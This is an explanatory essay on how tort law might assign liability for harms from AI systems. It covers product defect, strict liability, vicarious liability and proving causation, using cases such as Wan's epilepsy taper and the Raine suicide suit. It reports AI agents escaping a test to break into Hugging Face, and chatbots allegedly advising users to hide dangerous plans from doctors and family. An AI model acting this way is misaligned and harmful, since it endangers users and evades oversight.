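In 1944 California's Supreme Court heard the case of Gladys Escola, a waitress who was badly cut when a Coca-Cola bottle broke in her hand. Most of the judges upheld her award on *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a jury infer carelessness from the nature of the accident. Justice Roger Traynor wanted to make manufacturers liable for defective products without any proof of carelessness, partly because a customer can hardly be expected to know how the factory works. The court adopted his rule in 1963, and most other states followed.

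A product can be defective because something went wrong in making that particular item, because its design is unsafe, or because it lacks a proper warning. Escola's bottle was one bad bottle among many good ones. Every copy of a model is the same, so Ramakrishnan thinks a model's dangerous behaviour would probably count as a design flaw.

The widow must first persuade the court that the chatbot is a product. American law developed these rules for physical goods, and courts have usually refused to apply them to services or ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to pick and eat wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one.

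A chatbot resembles both the encyclopedia and the software. The widow's case is like *Winter* if she complains about the words of the answer, but it looks more like an ordinary product claim if she complains that the company released a drug adviser with no check for dangerous combinations. According to Ramakrishnan, no state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, although a federal judge in Florida let product claims against Character.AI go ahead in 2025. The question is easier for software inside a physical product, since a car with faulty braking software is still a defective car.

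In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from AI, published a model bill for states to adopt. The bill would declare the most advanced AI models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model.

If the chatbot is a product, the court needs a test for whether its design was defective. American courts use two.

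Under the **consumer expectations** test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Someone who asks a pharmacy's chatbot about two drugs does not expect it to approve a dangerous combination. The company would reply that it warned users to consult a pharmacist. California's courts allow this test only where ordinary experience tells people how safe the product should be, so it suits a case about a chatbot that encourages suicide better than one about a subtle error in an agent's code.

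**Risk and utility.** Under this test, the court asks whether the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Many states require the plaintiff to identify a safer, reasonable alternative design. The widow could point to the same chatbot with the $1 million database check. This weighing is similar to the Hand formula, but the jury judges the product rather than the company's behaviour. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

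It is fairly easy to prove that an outside check would have been a safer alternative, because an expert can add one and see what it catches. It is harder to prove that the developer should have trained the model differently, because training that corrects one bad behavior can create another, and experts may disagree about whether the alternative would have been safer overall.

Ramakrishnan is not sure that models should be treated as products. Products liability generally covers goods that a company sells or distributes commercially, which leaves out stolen models, many models that developers give away, and models that developers use only inside their own firms. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test. Nobody had sold Hugging Face a defective product, so its claim would more naturally rest on negligence. Ramakrishnan also worries that product rules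 focus the jury on the finished product and its customers rather than on the developer's procedures and the other people those procedures put at risk.

England's rules are narrower. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for a product that is less safe than people are entitled to expect. According to SCL, the Taskforce thinks the Act typically applies only where AI is part of a physical object. On that view, it would cover a hospital robot but not a chatbot on a website. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reforms, is reviewing whether to change this. A 2024 European Union directive already counts software as a product.

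### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Some activities are so hazardous that whoever carries them out must pay for the damage, however careful they were. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's colliery. The mill owner was liable although he had not been negligent himself. English judges have since confined the rule to dangerous things that escape from the defendant's land, and it does not cover personal injury, so it would not help the widow.

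American courts built a broader category, whose standard example is blasting with explosives. Under the American Law Institute's current summary of the law, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. A pharmacy chatbot would meet neither requirement.

The debate is about more powerful systems. Gabriel Weil, the law professor whom Filan interviewed, wants strict liability for harms that no precaution would have prevented. Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced model reliably safe, so a developer could follow the best available practice and still release a model that causes a disaster. The victims would then have no careless act to sue over. They would be in the same position as the two people a year the pharmacy's check does not save, but the losses could be enormous. Weil wants courts to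 treat building and releasing such models as abnormally dangerous.

Supporters of strict liability see it as an ordinary business cost. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that it makes developers pay for the harm they cause and leads them to focus on making a system safe rather than on meeting a regulator's checklist.

Ramakrishnan's main answer is that AI companies earn only part of the value they create. A medical chatbot that spots a rare disease may save a patient's life but earn its developer only a few dollars. If the developer must also pay for every patient whom a reasonable answer happens to harm, it bears all the costs of giving medical advice and receives only part of the benefit, so its sensible response is to make the chatbot refuse medical questions. In another of his examples, a model makes sending emails much faster, and a criminal uses it to spread malware.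 Strict liability for all misuse would make the developer pay, which he thinks virtually every court would reject.

Weil has proposed that governments reward the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general grant would not change the company's incentives for any particular answer, because the company could take the money and still refuse every risky question. A subsidy would have to reward specific capabilities in specific circumstances, and he doubts that a legislature could design or would pass one.

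A narrower rule could apply only to especially dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan sees several problems here:

- American courts generally apply strict liability to the people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. Gun sellers have avoided it on this basis.
- As more companies build powerful models, their capabilities may become common, and an activity in common use no longer qualifies.
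- The boundary is hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid on its own seems abnormally dangerous, but one that can find flaws in sophisticated code is useful to the engineers defending the grid as well as to attackers. Deciding between them means weighing risks against benefits, which negligence law already does.

The first two problems concern existing doctrine, so a legislature could remove them. The Future of Life Institute has drafted a bill to do this. It would let people who suffer a catastrophic harm from an advanced model recover damages from its developer without proving negligence or a defect.

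The objection about lost benefits is also weaker for some harms than for others. Ramakrishnan concedes that strict liability limited to clear malfunctions would largely avoid it, because a clear malfunction is strong evidence of negligence anyway, but he thinks his own doctrine would achieve much the same result. The two approaches differ when a model malfunctions badly and the developer convinces the jury that it took every reasonable precaution. The victims would then be compensated only under strict liability. English law currently takes the view that is harsher on victims. Freshfields reports the Taskforce as saying that "the risk of harm lies where it falls" outside the narrow product rules unless fault is proved.

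### Vicarious liability and non-delegable duties

If a human pharmacist had carelessly approved the ibuprofen, the widow would not need to show that the pharmacy's managers had done anything wrong. Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer must pay for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work. At first sight, this rule suits an AI agent that does an employee's job.

Vicarious liability fails because it requires someone else to have committed a tort, and an AI system cannot commit one because it has no legal personality. The Taskforce rejects vicarious liability for AI on this basis, although an employer remains liable when a human employee uses AI carelessly. Oddly, replacing the pharmacist with a chatbot therefore removes one of the widow's best grounds for suing.

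Some American scholars would close this gap by treating an AI system as if it were an employee. Ramakrishnan objects that many such proposals amount to strict liability, since the company would pay however careful it had been. It is also unclear what a court should compare a chatbot with. Courts judge a pharmacist against a reasonable pharmacist, but they could judge a chatbot against a person, an average chatbot or the best one available.

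An exception in English law may help some victims. An organisation with a "non-delegable" duty can give the work to somebody else but remains responsible if it goes wrong. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority had a duty to see that whoever taught her took proper care.

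In its final statement the Taskforce applied this idea to AI. Its examples, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), are a hospital's duty to treat patients safely and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. A hospital would probably be liable if an AI system harmed a patient, even if the decision to use the system had been reasonable. This goes a little beyond *Woodland*, where the claim was that people had been careless. If nobody had been careless, a judge would have to decide what it means for a machine to fall short of proper care. The widow could rely on this argument only if the court accepted that a pharmacy owes its customers a similar duty.

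A company can also be liable for its own part in what an AI system does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal awarded Jake Moffatt about C$650 plus interest and fees after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this remarkable and held that the airline had failed to take reasonable care over what its chatbot told customers. Ramakrishnan notes that a California statute now prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. The Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what a system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

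### One rule for all AI, or several

Ramakrishnan wants negligence to be the foundation of liability because it can cover almost anything a general-purpose model might do. Abraham and Sharkey accept negligence for some AI, but they think looking for a single rule is a mistake. They consider it unworkable to treat all AI as a product, treat all of it as a service, or give all of it the kind of immunity that American websites have for their users' posts. They would use negligence, products liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on what the AI was doing and what kind of harm resulted.

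Applying different liability rules to different uses of AI would reverse a long trend, because over the centuries judges have replaced many specialised rules with the general duty to take reasonable care. The approach would be practical in some cases. Courts could easily treat a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian as a defective product, and they could apply defamation law when a chatbot invents a criminal record for somebody. But the same model might answer a medical question, write software and book a flight, and each task could fall under a different rule. The parties would then spend time and money arguing about which rule applied.

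The American Law Institute may influence how judges choose. Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld of New York University lead its AI project. The institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* limits the project to bodily injury and property damage. Defamation, privacy and copyright have their own projects. The AI project will propose principles because, as Geistfeld said in 2024, there were not yet enough AI cases to restate. It is still under way, and its results will bind nobody unless courts or legislatures adopt them.

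### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle several of these disputes by statute, and its members have proposed very different ways of doing so. None of the bills and drafts below has become law.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems to be products and let injured people sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, careless instructions or warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling a system in an unreasonably dangerous condition. The last ground is strict liability, which applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care".

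A plaintiff claiming careless design would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative design, though not if the company's design was "manifestly unreasonable". The court could also infer a defect from the accident itself, much as in *Byrne v Boadle*. The bill does not require an alternative design for strict liability, so plaintiffs with none to offer would probably try to rely on that ground.

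The bill would fill some of the gaps in negligence law by counting financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress as harm. It would also void terms of service that waive a user's rights or rule out a particular court or procedure, which would threaten the arbitration clauses that AI companies use. States could keep stronger protections.

The widow's case might proceed against a different defendant from the one the English Taskforce would expect. If the pharmacy had licensed a finished chatbot and used it as intended, the court would dismiss the pharmacy once the developer was before the court and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction, the pharmacy could be liable in its place.

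Other proposals in 2026 were less developed. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March discussion draft would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Stone, a lawyer at Barnes & Thornburg. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September Senate draft also included a duty of care but would override state AI laws. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act took the opposite approach. It would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat (2025).

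The SAFE AI Act is mainly a plan for federal safety testing, but according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that means liability without proof of carelessness, developers would be liable for their AI agents roughly as employers are for their employees under vicarious liability. Hugging Face would clearly benefit in a case like the July break-in. The pharmacy's customer might not, since he was using the chatbot himself and may not count as a third party. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), with two Democrats and one Republican as sponsors. In early December the text was still a discussion draft.

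## Proving that an AI system caused the harm

A plaintiff who has shown a legal wrong must still prove that it caused her injury. Under the usual test, called the but-for test, she must show that she would not have been hurt but for the defendant's wrong. If she would have been hurt anyway, she loses, however badly the defendant behaved.

In 1966, three night watchmen went to a London hospital, vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty did not examine them and sent word that they should go home and call their own doctors. One of them, William Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning that afternoon. In *Barnett v Chelsea & Kensington Hospital* (1969), the judge found that the doctor had been negligent. Barnett's widow still lost, because even if the doctor had examined him, he would probably not have received the antidote in time.

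The pharmacy customer who died after a chatbot approved ibuprofen with his blood thinner could be in a similar position. Suppose he had taken the two together for months, ignored his doctor's warnings and asked the chatbot only out of curiosity. A database check would have produced another warning, but he would probably have ignored that too. His widow could prove that the pharmacy was careless and still lose, because she couldn't show that the check would have saved him.

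Most injuries have many but-for causes. The defendant's wrong only has to be one of them, not the main one, provided its connection to the injury is not legally too remote.

### When several causes combine

The but-for test fails when each of two causes would have been enough alone to produce the harm. In 1918 a railway engine in Minnesota started a fire that merged with another and burned a man's property. The railway would escape liability under a strict but-for test, since the other fire might have done the same damage. Anyone who had carelessly started the other fire would escape liability for the same reason. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the state's highest court allowed the jury to hold the railway liable if its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage.

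Many American courts now ask in all sorts of cases whether the wrong was a "substantial factor" in the harm, as the jury did with Nissan's brakes. California's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. A judge can add the but-for test by including the instruction's optional last sentence, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Without that sentence, the standard sounds easier to satisfy than the but-for test. The American Law Institute has dropped the phrase "substantial factor" from its summary of the law because it confused people, and uses the but-for test with a special rule for cases like the two fires.

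The English substitute is "material contribution". In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed a lung disease from silica dust. Some of the dust came from grinders whose extraction equipment his employer had failed to maintain, and more came from a hammer whose dust nobody then knew how to extract. He could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without the grinder dust, but he won because that dust had contributed materially to his disease.

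The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce added this principle to the final version of its statement on AI. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why courts could not apply it to harms from AI. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. Both carelessly discharge the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution over a threshold.

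With only two plants, the but-for test may work well. If harm begins at 100 units and each plant discharges 50, removing either discharge prevents the harm. The principle becomes necessary when a third plant also discharges 50. Any two plants are then enough to cause the harm, so each company can truthfully say the river would have been polluted without its discharge.

It is unclear how far this would help someone hurt by a chatbot. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), a barrister's guide to the statement, describes the principle as applying only where there are several wrongdoers. That is narrower than the steelworker's own case, where one source of dust was nobody's fault. On the narrow reading, a plaintiff could not use the principle if her breakdown came partly from a careless chatbot design and partly from an illness she already had.

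### From a design choice to a death

In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, the legal scholar Kim (2023) objects to the phrase harm "caused by AI". She prefers "AI-mediated" harm, because the risks come from what people do in building and using these systems, and she thinks the main difficulty is that the causes are spread over so many people. Her wording fits what a plaintiff has to prove. The plaintiff must show both that a chatbot's answer led to the injury and that the answer, or the plaintiff's response to it, would have been different if the company had not committed the alleged wrong.

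A recent case shows how many steps it can take to prove that an AI system caused harm. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman in Seattle, took 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to prevent seizures from severe epilepsy. She died in February 2026, and on 27 October her parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes their account, which no court has yet tested. Amazon had told Wan that it was eliminating her job. She worried that the drug was affecting her speech, and she wanted to be more fluent in interviews. Her parents allege that ChatGPT, then running the GPT-4o model, gave her a plan to reduce her dose to zero in about 25 days, starting on 16 January.

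| Link | What her parents allege | What OpenAI could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Design choice | OpenAI put engagement and growth ahead of safeguards | Whether a reasonable safeguard would have caught requests like hers |
| Model behaviour | The model acted as a warm, knowledgeable guide on medical matters | Whether the safeguard would have changed this |
| Particular output | A schedule for stopping the drug, and advice not to tell her doctor | Whether other answers, which told her to talk to doctors, were warning enough |
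| Reliance | She followed the plan and declined a blood test that would have measured the drug | Whether she would have stopped the drug anyway |
| Injury | The taper contributed to her death | Whether her epilepsy would have killed her anyway |

The evidence on reliance looks fairly good for the parents. A test after their daughter's death found 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre of blood, against a laboratory range of 3 to 14. Levels can change after death, but this one is consistent with her having cut her dose drastically. She also averaged more than 1,500 messages a week to ChatGPT in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026).

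Both sides could use the chat logs. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Wan asked about her concerns over the taper at least 158 times. Someone who keeps asking whether a plan is safe might well have dropped it if told it wasn't. But the chatbot did occasionally tell her to talk to her doctors, and she had wanted to lower the dose before it drew up a schedule, so OpenAI can argue that she would have disregarded firmer advice too.

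The medical link is harder to prove. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a diagnosis doctors use when they can find no other cause. It does not identify what triggered the death. About 1 in 1,000 adults with epilepsy dies this way each year, including people who take their medicine, and the risk is higher for those with frequent convulsions. Her parents allege that she had seizures while she was reducing the drug, which would support their case.

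Proving causation also depends heavily on what the parents say OpenAI should have done. The US label for lamotrigine recommends reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks. The original 25-day plan was slower than that, although ChatGPT allegedly sped it up later. If the parents complained only that the taper was too fast, OpenAI could answer that a taper at the fastest pace the label recommends might have ended the same way. Their case is stronger if they argue that ChatGPT was wrong to design any taper for a woman with severe epilepsy and help her hide it from her doctor. The court would then compare what happened with what would have happened if she had stayed on lamotrigine or changed her treatment under medical supervision.

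A long causal chain can fall short of the standard of proof even if each link is likely. Suppose a juror thinks each of four independent links is 80% likely. The chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, while the balance of probabilities requires more than 50%. Jurors seldom calculate like this, and real links are rarely independent. For example, logs showing that someone followed a chatbot's dosing schedule to the milligram would strengthen the case both that the chatbot produced the schedule and that the person relied on it.

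### Finding out what the model would have done

The black-box problem is also less serious for causation than it may seem, because the plaintiff needs to know only whether the chatbot would have written a sentence with the missing safeguard in place, not why it wrote it. The Taskforce thinks AI's opacity can make this difficult, but that the problem is "neither more severe nor different in kind" when compared with those in other fields. This is a prediction, since very few AI cases have reached the English courts.

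One way to find out is to run the model again. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), a law firm's summary of the statement, reports that the Taskforce expects experts to examine the prompts and try different scenarios to see how the output came about. An ideal experiment would give the same version of the model the same conversation many times, with and without the safeguard.

Many runs are needed because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer in one run and a dangerous one in the next. Suppose the model produces a dangerous plan in 900 of 1,000 runs without the safeguard and in 90 of 1,000 with it. The safeguard prevents 810 of the 900 dangerous plans, so there is a 90% chance that it would have prevented the one the plaintiff received. If the safeguard reduces the number only to 600, the chance falls to 33%, and she has not proved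 this link.

If the dangerous answer is extremely rare, that may help the company argue that it was not careless, but it is irrelevant to causation. If the answer appears in 30 runs in a million without the safeguard and 3 in a million with it, the safeguard would still probably have prevented it. Testing something this rare would take far more runs.

The experiment has other weaknesses. A chatbot's answer can depend on things outside the visible conversation, such as the company's standing instructions to the model or saved details about the user. In a long conversation, the user's later messages also depend on the earlier replies. An expert can replay what Wan typed, but if the first answer had been a refusal, her next message would have been different. No test of GPT-4o can show whether she would have called her doctor, rephrased the question until she got a schedule, or asked another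 company's chatbot.

The right version of the model may also be hard to get. Companies update their models often, sometimes without changing the name, and a test on the new version may be weak evidence of how the old one behaved. OpenAI says it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about a day after Wan died. A company may still have a model it has removed from a product, and a plaintiff can use discovery to ask for access to it. She would also need the matching filters and settings.

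**Chat logs** are usually the best evidence of what the system wrote and when, but they do not show whether the user believed it or what the user did afterward. They may also be missing. OpenAI normally erases chats within about 30 days after a user deletes them, although in 2025 a federal magistrate judge in a copyright case temporarily ordered it to keep them. If an AI agent acts through other companies' software, the records may be spread across several systems, or may not exist if nobody turned on logging. According to Mandagere, English courts may read the plaintiff's evidence more generously if a developer failed to record certain inputs that it should have recorded.

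Internal tests can show that a developer knew about a dangerous behaviour and how much a proposed fix reduced it. But a test on invented users does not show what happened to a real user, and a result from an early version may no longer hold for the released product.

To connect these pieces, Wan's parents would probably need one expert to explain the model and another to explain the epilepsy. The judge can exclude an expert whose methods are unreliable. Neither expert could say with any authority what Wan would have done after a refusal, so jurors would have to infer that from her messages and the testimony of people who knew her.

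### Several companies, or an earlier illness

When several companies supply parts of a system, each may blame the others, but this does not always defeat the claim. Suppose the developer of the pharmacy's chatbot left out a filter for dangerous drug combinations, the pharmacy left out its database check, and either safeguard alone would have stopped the answer. Both omissions pass the but-for test, and the widow can recover from either company.

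Now suppose that a warning could reach the customer only if the developer's model flagged the danger and the pharmacy's website displayed the flag. The model raised no flag, and the pharmacy had switched off the display. Each company can say that even if it had done its own part, the customer would have seen no warning. Alabama's highest court considered a similar problem in *Saunders System v. Adams* (1928), about a hired car with bad brakes, and held that the brakes could not have caused the accident if the driver never tried to use them. A court that reasoned the same way about both companies would leave the widow with nothing. The substantial-factor test can avoid this kind of result, although judges disagree on how to treat two failures to act.

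A defendant can argue that an earlier illness caused the harm. According to Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, OpenAI disputes the cause of Adam Raine's death in its answer to his parents' suit and points to problems he already had. It also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis lines and other help more than 100 times. Calvert thinks causation has to be decided case by case because so many things influence a suicide. Suicide also complicates proof of causation because it involves the person's own decision.

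A user's prior illness does not excuse the defendant if the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. A vulnerable user may even be the one a safeguard was most likely to save. But the plaintiff has to separate the chatbot's effect from the course the illness would have taken without it, and doctors often cannot predict that course for depression or psychosis.

### General and specific causation

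When an injury has other common causes, courts often split causation into two questions. **General causation** is whether the product can cause this type of injury, and **specific causation** is whether it caused this plaintiff's injury. A study of a million chatbot users might establish that chatbots can cause psychosis but leave open whether one caused a particular plaintiff's psychosis, because people also become psychotic without using a chatbot.

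Courts sometimes use statistics to get from one to the other. Suppose that over a year 20 out of every 10,000 people suffer a certain injury if they do not use a chatbot, and 30 out of every 10,000 do if they use it. The relative risk, or RR, is the second rate divided by the first:

RR = 30 / 20 = 1.5

Of the 30 injured users, 20 would have been injured anyway and 10 are extra. If nothing distinguishes one victim from another, the chance that the chatbot caused any particular injury is 10 out of 30. The general formula is:

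Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR = 0.5 / 1.5 = 33%

None of the 30 meets the balance of probabilities, so all of them lose, even though the chatbot caused a third of their injuries. If the chatbot had ten million users, the company would cause 10,000 injuries a year and owe nothing for them. The rule can also make the company pay too much. If the rate rose from 20 to 50, RR would be 2.5 and the probability that the chatbot caused any one victim's injury would be 60%. All 50 victims could win, and the company would pay for 20 injuries it did not cause.

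The probability passes 50% only when RR is above 2, so some courts have looked for a doubling of the risk. A federal appeals court did so in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, where families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. In *XYZ v Schering Health Care* (2002), an English judge rejected claims by women who had suffered blood clots after taking newer contraceptive pills. He found that these pills carried about 1.7 times the risk of older ones, which gives a probability of 41% under the formula.

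The formula depends on several assumptions. The study must compare people who are otherwise alike. Lonely or distressed people may talk to chatbots more, which would raise the injury rate among users even if the chatbots were harmless. The plaintiff must also resemble the people in the study. Figures for adults who use a chatbot for ten minutes a day are little help in estimating the risk to a teenager who talks to a different version of it all night.

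A less obvious assumption is that the product never prevents the injury. Suppose the chatbot talks 5 of the original 20 people out of harming themselves and drives 15 others to do it. The total is still 30, so RR is still 1.5. But the chatbot caused 15 of the 30 injuries, or 50% rather than 33%. This could easily matter for a product that comforts some users and harms others.

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland, in *Relation of Probability of Causation to Relative Risk and Doubling Dose* (1999), criticised courts for treating the formula as the probability of causation. The formula counts extra cases but misses people who fell ill sooner because of the exposure but would have fallen ill eventually without it. If a chatbot brought on a psychosis at 20 that would otherwise have started at 40, it did serious harm, but a study that only counted cases over a lifetime would not detect that harm.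 Greenland argued that the true probability can be much higher than the formula suggests, and that these studies alone usually cannot establish it.

Others object that a group average should not decide an individual's case. In 2011 several judges of the UK Supreme Court warned against relying on such statistics alone. A plaintiff can often raise her probability above the group's with evidence about her own case. If doctors rule out the other likely causes, or the logs show her beliefs changing in step with the chatbot's replies, her probability may exceed 50% even though the group's is 33%. A long history of the same illness could lower her probability.

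In the Wan case, the most useful statistics would be about epilepsy drugs rather than chatbots. She died around the end of the planned taper, which suggests a link, but a doctor would want to compare her risk in those weeks with her risk on her usual dose. If stopping the drug tripled the risk, the formula would give a 67% probability that the taper caused her death. Her parents would still have to show that OpenAI's wrongful conduct caused the taper.

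### The social-media trials in Los Angeles

Few of these arguments about chatbots have reached a jury. The nearest comparison is a set of Los Angeles cases in which young people say that social-media companies' addictive designs damaged their mental health. Thousands are pending before one state judge, Carolyn Kuhl. Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025) reports that in November 2025 she cleared the way for juries to hear the first of them. These early trials, called "bellwether" trials, give both sides an idea of what the remaining cases are worth.

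The first plaintiff, identified in court papers as K.G.M., was a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Meta, which owns Instagram, argued that her mental health problems were separate from her use of social media and pointed to her turbulent home life.

Jurors could find that Meta's conduct had helped cause K.G.M.'s harm even if they believed that her family life had also hurt her badly. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) asked them whether Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and then whether this negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." It asked the same causation question about Meta's failure to warn.

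On 25 March 2026 the jury answered yes. It also found that the negligence of YouTube, which Google owns, was a substantial factor, according to Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). The jurors reached their decision on the ninth day of deliberations, splitting ten to two on negligence and harm, according to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million*. That vote would not normally have been enough in a federal court.

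The plaintiff had to prove that the design of the companies' platforms caused K.G.M.'s harm. A federal statute generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so Kuhl repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). A finding that upsetting videos had made K.G.M. ill would not have been enough.

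That distinction is difficult to draw in practice because users encounter an app's design and content together. The companies asked Kuhl to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, and on 9 June she refused. She found "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any content", according to OpenClassActions' *Meta, YouTube Denied New Trial After $6M Addiction Verdict* (2026). Her ruling means that a reasonable jury could have reached this conclusion on the evidence, not necessarily that the jury was right. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

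Before the next trials, the two sides disputed what jurors should hear about other possible causes of the harm. One dispute concerned alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence is relevant because violence at home can cause depression and anxiety on its own. It can also prejudice jurors against a family or distract them from the product. And it may help the defence less than it seems to, since an unhappy child may be more likely to turn to a phone and more easily harmed by it.

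Anyone who sues a chatbot company over a mental injury can expect the same inquiry into her family, her medical records and her past. The second Los Angeles trial may show how another jury deals with such evidence. Meta settled on 30 October, during jury selection, which left Snap, the company behind Snapchat, as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

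## When a person's own act lies between the AI system and the harm

The but-for test is only the first part of proving causation. Every injury has but-for causes that go back indefinitely, including the births of everyone involved, so the law limits which consequences of a wrong a defendant is liable for. American lawyers call this limit proximate cause, and English lawyers call it legal causation and remoteness. It matters in chatbot cases because a chatbot seldom injures anyone directly. Usually a person reads what the chatbot wrote and then does the harm, and the company can blame that person's decision.

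### Which consequences count

The basic test is foreseeability. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire and burned the wharf. The ship's operators should have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but the trial judge found that they could not have known it would burn on water. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the operators did not have to pay for the fire damage.

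Courts also ask whether the harm came from the risk that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. The American Law Institute's current summary of the law gives the example of a hunter who hands his loaded shotgun to a child. This is careless because she might shoot somebody, so if she instead breaks her toe by dropping the gun, the hunter does not owe her damages.

The same idea limits liability for bad advice. In 1996 the English judge Lord Hoffmann described a mountaineer who asks a doctor about his knee. The doctor carelessly tells him it is fit, so he goes on a climb he would otherwise have skipped and suffers an injury unrelated to his knee. The doctor is not liable, although the advice was a but-for cause and climbing accidents are foreseeable. A company whose chatbot gave the same advice would have the same defence.

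Judges once treated a deliberate human act as breaking the chain of causation almost automatically. Now they usually ask whether the defendant should have guarded against that kind of act. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a training exercise slipped away while their guards slept, took a yacht and damaged another. Britain's highest court held that the government could be liable because the guards were there to prevent this kind of escape.

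A defendant can be liable in this way for words alone. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station broadcast clues to the location of a travelling disc jockey and gave cash to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road and killed him. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because reckless driving by young listeners was a foreseeable result of the contest.

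### When users harm themselves

For a long time, American courts treated suicide as the clearest example of an act that breaks the chain of causation. Charles Scheffer was badly hurt in a train collision in 1874 and killed himself eight months later. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Co.* (1881), the US Supreme Court held that his own act was the proximate cause of his death, so the railroad did not have to pay for it.

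Courts have since made exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court kept the old rule for people who understood what they were doing and could have stopped themselves. The court allowed a claim if the defendant's negligence had produced an uncontrollable impulse, or if the defendant had intended to cause serious distress and this was a substantial factor in the suicide. Hospitals and jails can also be liable for failing to prevent the suicide of someone in their care, since doing so is part of their job.

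English law has moved further from the old rule. Thomas Corr, a factory engineer, suffered a severe head injury when a machine malfunctioned. He became depressed and killed himself almost six years later. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), the House of Lords held his employer liable for the death because the accident had caused his depression, which had impaired his judgment.

Adam Raine's parents must bring their case within the American exceptions or persuade the court to go beyond them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called their suit the first of its kind against OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and soon confided in it about his anxiety. The chatbot allegedly became his closest confidant and began discussing suicide methods with him in January 2025. When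 he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the plans between the two of them and later offered to draft his suicide note. He died on 11 April. No court has tested these allegations.

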